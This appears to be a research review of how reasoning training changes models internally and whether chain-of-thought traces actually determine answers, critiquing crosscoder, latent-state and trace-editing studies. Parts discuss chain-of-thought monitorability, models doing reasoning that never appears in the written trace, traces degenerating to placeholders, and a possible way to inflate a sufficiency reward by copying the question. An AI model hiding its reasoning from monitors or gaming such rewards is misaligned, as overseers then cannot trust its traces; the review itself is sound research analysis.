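Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, found signs of new internal structure in distilled models. They trained crosscoders on three Qwen models and their R1-distilled versions, using 200 million tokens each of R1's traces and general text. Both models in each pair processed the same text, so differences in wording can't explain the results. Most of the 32,768 features were shared. Those that seemed specific to the distilled models included features for noticing a possible mistake and for verifying a calculation. The largest pair appeared to have more such features than the smaller ones.

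Baek and Tegmark tested whether these features had any effect by setting some of them to zero at words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". The distilled model then gave these words much lower scores as the next token, while the base model's scores barely changed.

That contrast comes partly from how they chose the features. They removed only features whose direction was longer in the distilled model than in the base model, and removing a longer direction changes a model's activations more. The base model had also given "wait" a low score to begin with.

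Steering with a single feature had more striking effects. Adding one feature made a distilled model reason at great length about "What is 5-1?" and check its answer several times. Adding another made its reasoning brief. When asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the model normally tried multiplication and a formula and expressed doubts before answering 64. With the second feature added, it noted that the numbers rise by 16, checked this and answered 64. The features changed how long the model reasoned and how often it checked, but the answer in this example stayed the same.

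It is also doubtful that the features are unique to the distilled models. Baek and Tegmark's crosscoder used the penalty that Minder and colleagues had found to make shared features look unique. They repeated their checks on several fine-tuned models, including an R1 student with further reinforcement learning. Depending on the model, 49.5% to 98.3% of the features that the penalty-based method classed as new were false detections. The problem was especially severe in the reasoning pair.

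Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a crosscoder to look for features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Both kinds included features classed as specific to the reasoning model. Steering with some of them made the model finish and give its answer, and steering in the opposite direction made it continue. If these features are new, training not only made "wait" more likely but also gave the model ways to make it less likely. The classification carries the same risk of false detections unless the method avoids the fault in the penalty.

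### Reasoning as switching between states

A list of features unique to one model would miss a new procedure that uses old features in a new order. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies how activations change over a whole trace. It compares three base models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with versions of them distilled from R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B.

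They split each trace into sentences and recorded the activations at the last token of each one. An encoder compressed every recording into a short list of numbers, z. Their statistical model then assumes that the network is always in one of a few hidden states, and that each state s has its own rule for the next sentence:

z_next = A_s · z + b_s + noise.

A table of probabilities describes how often one state follows another. A program finds the states, rules and probabilities that best fit the recordings. Some of the states match recognisable activities. In the smallest distilled model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those in which the model checked itself.

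The table shows three of the main measures, with the base model's value before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it. The effective number of states is 3 if a trace spends equal time in three states, and lower if it spends most of its time in one of them. The last column measures how much the switching between states differs from choosing the next state at random.

| Models | Effective number of states | Share of steps that stay in the same state | Distance from random switching |
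|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

A fourth measure, the spectral gap, shows how quickly the sequence of states stops depending on its starting point. This happened more slowly in the reasoning model in all four pairs. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that reasoning training reorganises the network's computation over time, and they treat the last column as the most consistent evidence.

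However, the last column adds little to the other two. If a model stays in its current state with probability p and otherwise moves to each other state with equal probability, its distance from random switching is p − 1/K, where K is the number of states. For the smallest pair, this gives 0.78 − 1/2.60 = 0.40 and 0.79 − 1/5.30 = 0.60, almost exactly the values in the table. In this pair, nearly all of the increase comes from the larger number of states.

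That number may depend on the length of the text. Each model processed its own answers, and reasoning models usually write much longer ones. The program adds a state only if the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity, which is more likely when there are more sentences. Longer answers could also increase the time spent in each state. A model that takes ten sentences to check a root will stay in a checking state longer than one that takes two, even if both do the same check.

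When Harrasse and colleagues used only school maths problems that both models had solved, the average stretch in one state still rose from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences in the 14-billion-weight pair. This rules out the explanation that they had merely compared right answers with wrong ones. Differences in persistence and switching also remained when they changed how they trained the encoder, and removing an assumption that favoured staying in the same state made almost no difference.

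Shuffling the sentences made the switching model's predictions worse than those of a simpler one-state model. Sentence order therefore matters, but it matters for the base models too, as it would for almost any coherent text. None of these controls gave the reasoning and base models the same text, so the study can't show whether training reorganised the computation or just made the answers longer and organised them differently.

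One of the main tests, called a causal state-swap ablation, kept the fitted rules but shuffled which rule belonged to which state. Predictions of the next sentence's activations became much worse, which shows that the differences between the rules are useful for prediction. But the word "causal" is misleading, because the swap changed only the statistical model, and the language model ran exactly as before. The test therefore doesn't show that the states affect what the language model does.

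The states contain information about whether a solution is likely to succeed. Harrasse and colleagues used them to choose among partial solutions by reasoning models, and this beat an ordinary majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.5 percentage points on average. This shows that the states are useful for prediction, but not that training created them or that the network uses them.

### Transplanting the states into a base model

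In a separate experiment, Harrasse and colleagues intervened on the network. They chose problems that a base model had failed in all eight attempts. As the model tried again, a program read its activations every 20 tokens and found the nearest state from the reasoning model. It then looked up the state most likely to come next in the reasoning model and pushed the base model's activations toward that state.

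With this steering, the base version of the smallest Qwen model solved 60% of the selected school maths problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 46%. On MATH-500 problems, they solved 24% and 33% respectively. Harrasse and colleagues compare these results with a score of zero for the unsteered models.

The zero comes from how they selected the problems. Some new attempts would succeed by chance alone, as with the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight attempts. A fair comparison needs eight new unsteered attempts at the same problems, and the paper reports none. It also doesn't report a test with random pushes, which matters because even noise had some effect on Ward and colleagues' distilled model.

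It is also unclear how much of the reasoning model's method the program transplanted. The reasoning models stayed in the same state from one sentence to the next about 80% of the time, so the most likely next state was usually the current one, and most of the pushes probably reinforced what the base model was already doing. The improvement may be real, but because controls are missing, it is weak evidence that new reasoning moved from one model to the other. Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiment has much better controls and is the strongest internal evidence in either direction.

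### Large internal changes from a narrow topic

Giving two models identical text rules out the text as the cause of a difference in their activations, but the difference may still not concern reasoning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. They trained 20 of these themselves, on invented documents containing false facts, and took the other 13 from earlier research. Of those 13, some had learned to give risky advice, others to play a word-guessing game, and one to express a love of cats after training on lists of numbers.

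The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the training. They looked only at the first five tokens of each sample, and for each position they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

They then used a method that translates activations into related words. For a small Gemma model that had learned false facts about baking, the average difference produced words such as "Culinary" and "masterful". Steering with the difference revealed more. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began a document about a method for baking cakes. Across the models, the steered text resembled the training data in format as well as topic.

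An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. It did over 30 times better on specific details. The training had evidently strongly affected the networks, even when they processed unrelated text.

The mark seems to be a kind of overfitting, in which the network learns what all its training examples have in common and applies it everywhere. Removing the average difference made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly prevented the effect.

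A model fine-tuned only on long maths solutions might acquire a similar mark. Its activations would then differ from the base model's on any text, and steering with the difference might make the base model write long solutions full of equations. That would look like transferred reasoning, though it might only reproduce the subject and layout of the training data. Reasoning traces are usually more varied than false facts about cakes, so the mark may be weaker, but researchers can't assume it is absent. Blackwell's *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* gives a small example of how misleading the size of an internal change can be. Of four kinds of text used to fine-tune a large Llama model, advertising copy changed its internal features the most and its output the least.

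Ward and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because they subtracted each model's overall average from its activations before backtracking, which cancels any shift that is the same everywhere. Venhoff and colleagues' directions could still contain a general push towards the reasoning model's way of writing, which might be why steering with the wrong category still closed 20–28% of the gap.

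A better control would be a third model, fine-tuned on the same problems in the same format but with the reasoning steps damaged. If its activations differed from the base model's in the same way as the reasoning model's did, the difference would probably come from the topic or format. If a direction improved the base model's accuracy only when it came from the model trained on intact reasoning, topic and format could not explain the improvement.

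## Whether the written steps determine the answer

One test is to edit a model's reasoning trace before it answers and see whether the answer changes. This is simpler than comparing two models internally, which requires access to their activations. If a model has learned to write long, careful solutions but would give the same answers without them, the solutions are closer to style than to reasoning. Unlike the experiments with corrupted training examples, this test changes only the text the model reads before it answers, not its weights.

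### Four ways to edit a trace

The standard edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a chat model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tests.

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The missing steps did not affect the answer | The model used the missing steps |
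| Insert an error and let the model continue | The model ignored the step or corrected the error | The model used the step |
| Paraphrase the trace | The exact wording did not matter | The wording carried information, or the paraphrase altered the meaning |
| Replace the trace with filler, such as dots | The model did not need the content | The content mattered, or the filler confused the model |

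The model was clearly using its trace on one question, which says that 30% of a group own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the whole group owns at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret after an inserted error, because the model may have rechecked its work and corrected the error. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by corrupting one step and deleting everything after it, so the model cannot correct the error in writing. Paraphrasing has a different weakness. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as deliberate errors did, so the study treats paraphrasing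 as a form of damage.

Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the trace varied widely between tests. On algebra word problems, answers with the full trace differed from answers with no trace in more than 60% of cases. On three school science tests, they differed in less than 10%. Filler in place of the trace never raised accuracy, and paraphrasing the trace hardly changed it. How much answers depended on the trace also had little relation to how much the trace helped. On a logic test, traces raised accuracy by just one point, yet only the algebra answers depended on them more.

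On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the larger model did. Larger models also depended less on their traces when adding numbers, especially for easy sums. A model may therefore stop needing its trace because it has improved at the task.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed two properties of traces through RLVR. Causal importance measures how much a model's answer depends on its trace. They cut the trace after each token k and record p_k, the probability the model then gives to the answer it eventually chose. If the whole trace has T tokens,

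CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.2 during the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between those values is about 0.40, so the causal importance is about 0.20. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, causal importance is zero.

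The measure also depends on when the model reaches its answer. If the same jump came after a tenth of the trace, causal importance would be only 0.04, although the early steps would matter just as much. So a low score can mean that the model reached its answer early and used the rest of the trace to check it.

Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then asks GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

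The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks with automatically generated problems, including matrix operations, small sudokus, geometry and word sorting. For each task, the team ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarded only the final answer and allowed traces of up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy generally rose, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1.

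In the matrix tasks, for example, the model stopped writing out the intermediate matrices and just listed the operations to perform. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up with the trace "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. So the typical failure seems to have been a vague sentence or two, rather than a long, convincing solution that the model ignored. Across tasks, longer traces tended to score higher on both measures.

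A good control supports the conclusion that these traces did little. The team trained more copies of the model to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained with traces finished about five points behind those trained without them, but on the other tasks they finished 18 points ahead.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks. The results also varied with model size. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on most tasks, while sufficiency generally rose for one with 7 billion.

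On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% after training, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. But neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures whether the working is correct. One problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. In the sample trace from before training, the model stopped without calculating anything. In the one from after training, it described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which gives 4.5. The region is actually a square, whose area is also 4.5.

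### Training that makes the trace matter

Yu and colleagues suspected that on some tasks the model never wrote a useful trace for RLVR to reinforce. They picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and, before RLVR, fine-tuned the model on traces from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. This fine-tuning trained the model on the steps but not on the marked final answers. The table gives approximate averages after RLVR.

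| Example traces before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Written steps were evidently useful on these tasks, but RLVR alone had not led the model to produce them. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned new methods from o3-mini's traces or began using ones it already had.

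The team also tried changing the reward, without any example traces. They added either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = correctness + α · SR, or reward = correctness + β · CIR.

Weights of 1 worked best. Rewarding either property generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the team also computed a stricter score after removing any restatement of the question, and this score rose too.

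A trace that determines the answer can still be nonsense. In one task, a model must find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. One trace, from a model rewarded for causal importance, contains two lists of apparently arbitrary numbers and ends with the answer 557. The model probably got 557 from its trace, since nothing in such a question suggests that number.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a similar method that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's output. The method made traces more relevant to the final answer even in models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded.

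### Reasoning models that stop writing traces

Further training can also remove the trace altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. The example answers contained an explanation but no separate reasoning trace, as is common in training data.

They call a trace valid if it is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the final answer. They count three kinds of failure: empty, missing and unfinished traces. They also measure accuracy on only the responses with valid traces. None of these measures shows whether a trace is correct or affects the answer.

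Qwen3-8B's usual format inserts an empty trace into any training example that lacks one, so ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to leave its traces empty. The table compares this with four variants, with results given as percentages. Each test used 256 questions, and the results after training are averages over two runs.

| Training | Chemistry accuracy | Valid traces, chemistry | School maths accuracy | Valid traces, school maths |
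|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| Empty traces (usual format) | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| No trace markers | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Empty traces, excluded from the training signal | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Final responses only | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Traces written by GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

With the usual format, chemistry accuracy nearly doubled while valid traces disappeared. The model may still have reasoned in writing by moving its working into the reply, since the training answers included explanations. Some of the gain may also come from finishing more often. Before fine-tuning, 27% of its chemistry responses never got past the trace, and 39.6% of the rest were correct.

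In school maths, accuracy fell by about 16 points to 79.5%, but it stayed at 98% among responses with valid traces. Nearly all the loss came from traces the model failed to finish, a narrower cause than the one Twist and colleagues suggest, which is that the model reasoned less often but no worse. Unfinished traces, which yield no final answer, made up 18.2% of the responses, and empty traces made up 21.7%. To reach 79.5% overall, the model must have been right on about 94% of the responses with empty traces. It may have left the trace empty mainly on easier problems, but it could clearly solve many problems without one.

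The variants that preserved traces avoided rewarding the model for an empty one. Twist and colleagues either left the empty reasoning section out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, trained on the final response alone, or filled the section with GPT-5-mini's reasoning. These fixes don't work for every model. After training on GPT-5-mini's traces, Olmo-3-7B produced valid traces for only 21.9% of the school maths problems. Qwen3-14B also lost its chemistry traces while its accuracy rose, so the original problem isn't limited to the smallest models.

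### When accuracy and dependence change separately

If accuracy and dependence on the trace both rise after training, as on the hardest MATH problems, the written steps probably help produce the extra correct answers. Cutting the trained model's traces would test this, because the gain should shrink if the steps help. Even if it does, the model may have been able to do this working before training and only started writing it down afterward, which would be elicitation.

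When accuracy rises but dependence on the trace doesn't, as on the matrix tasks, the gain probably doesn't come from better use of the trace. The model may have learned the answer format, memorised answers or found a shortcut. It may also have become better at working out the answer in its activations. For example, a model that once needed a written line of working to find 24% of 30% might now do it in a single pass through the network. That improvement in reasoning would make it less dependent on the trace.

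A model's answers can also come to depend more on its written steps without any gain in accuracy. The rewards for causal importance and sufficiency had this effect compared with ordinary RLVR. A model trained this way may reach its answers differently, and its test score would not show it. The change isn't necessarily an improvement, because mistakes in the steps are also more likely to carry into the answer.

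If training makes the traces longer and more careful-sounding but raises neither accuracy nor the answer's dependence on the trace, the most likely explanation is a change of style. The test needs problems that leave room for improvement, because a model that already solves nearly all of them without a trace can't gain much on either measure.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

If a model gives the same answer after researchers delete its trace, it didn't need the trace for that answer. It may still have reasoned, because the network's layers can carry out several steps before the model writes a token. Lanham and colleagues say they had no independent way to observe this process. In 2023 they found no benefit from filler text, but Claude Opus 4.5 later did better at arithmetic after writing meaningless numbers. This suggests that some newer models can use the extra passes through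 the network for work that never appears in the text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without a written trace when their base models had lower perplexity, so this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. For example, a looped transformer runs some layers more than once for each token, which gives it more steps before it writes anything.

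If a new model depends less on its trace than an older one, the reason may be better pretraining rather than fine-tuning. To separate the two, researchers have to compare models that share a base. They can also test the base model and the trained model on new problems without letting either write a trace. If the trained model still does better, that gain doesn't depend on what it writes before answering. Researchers would then have to test its activations to find out whether it had learned a method or a shortcut.
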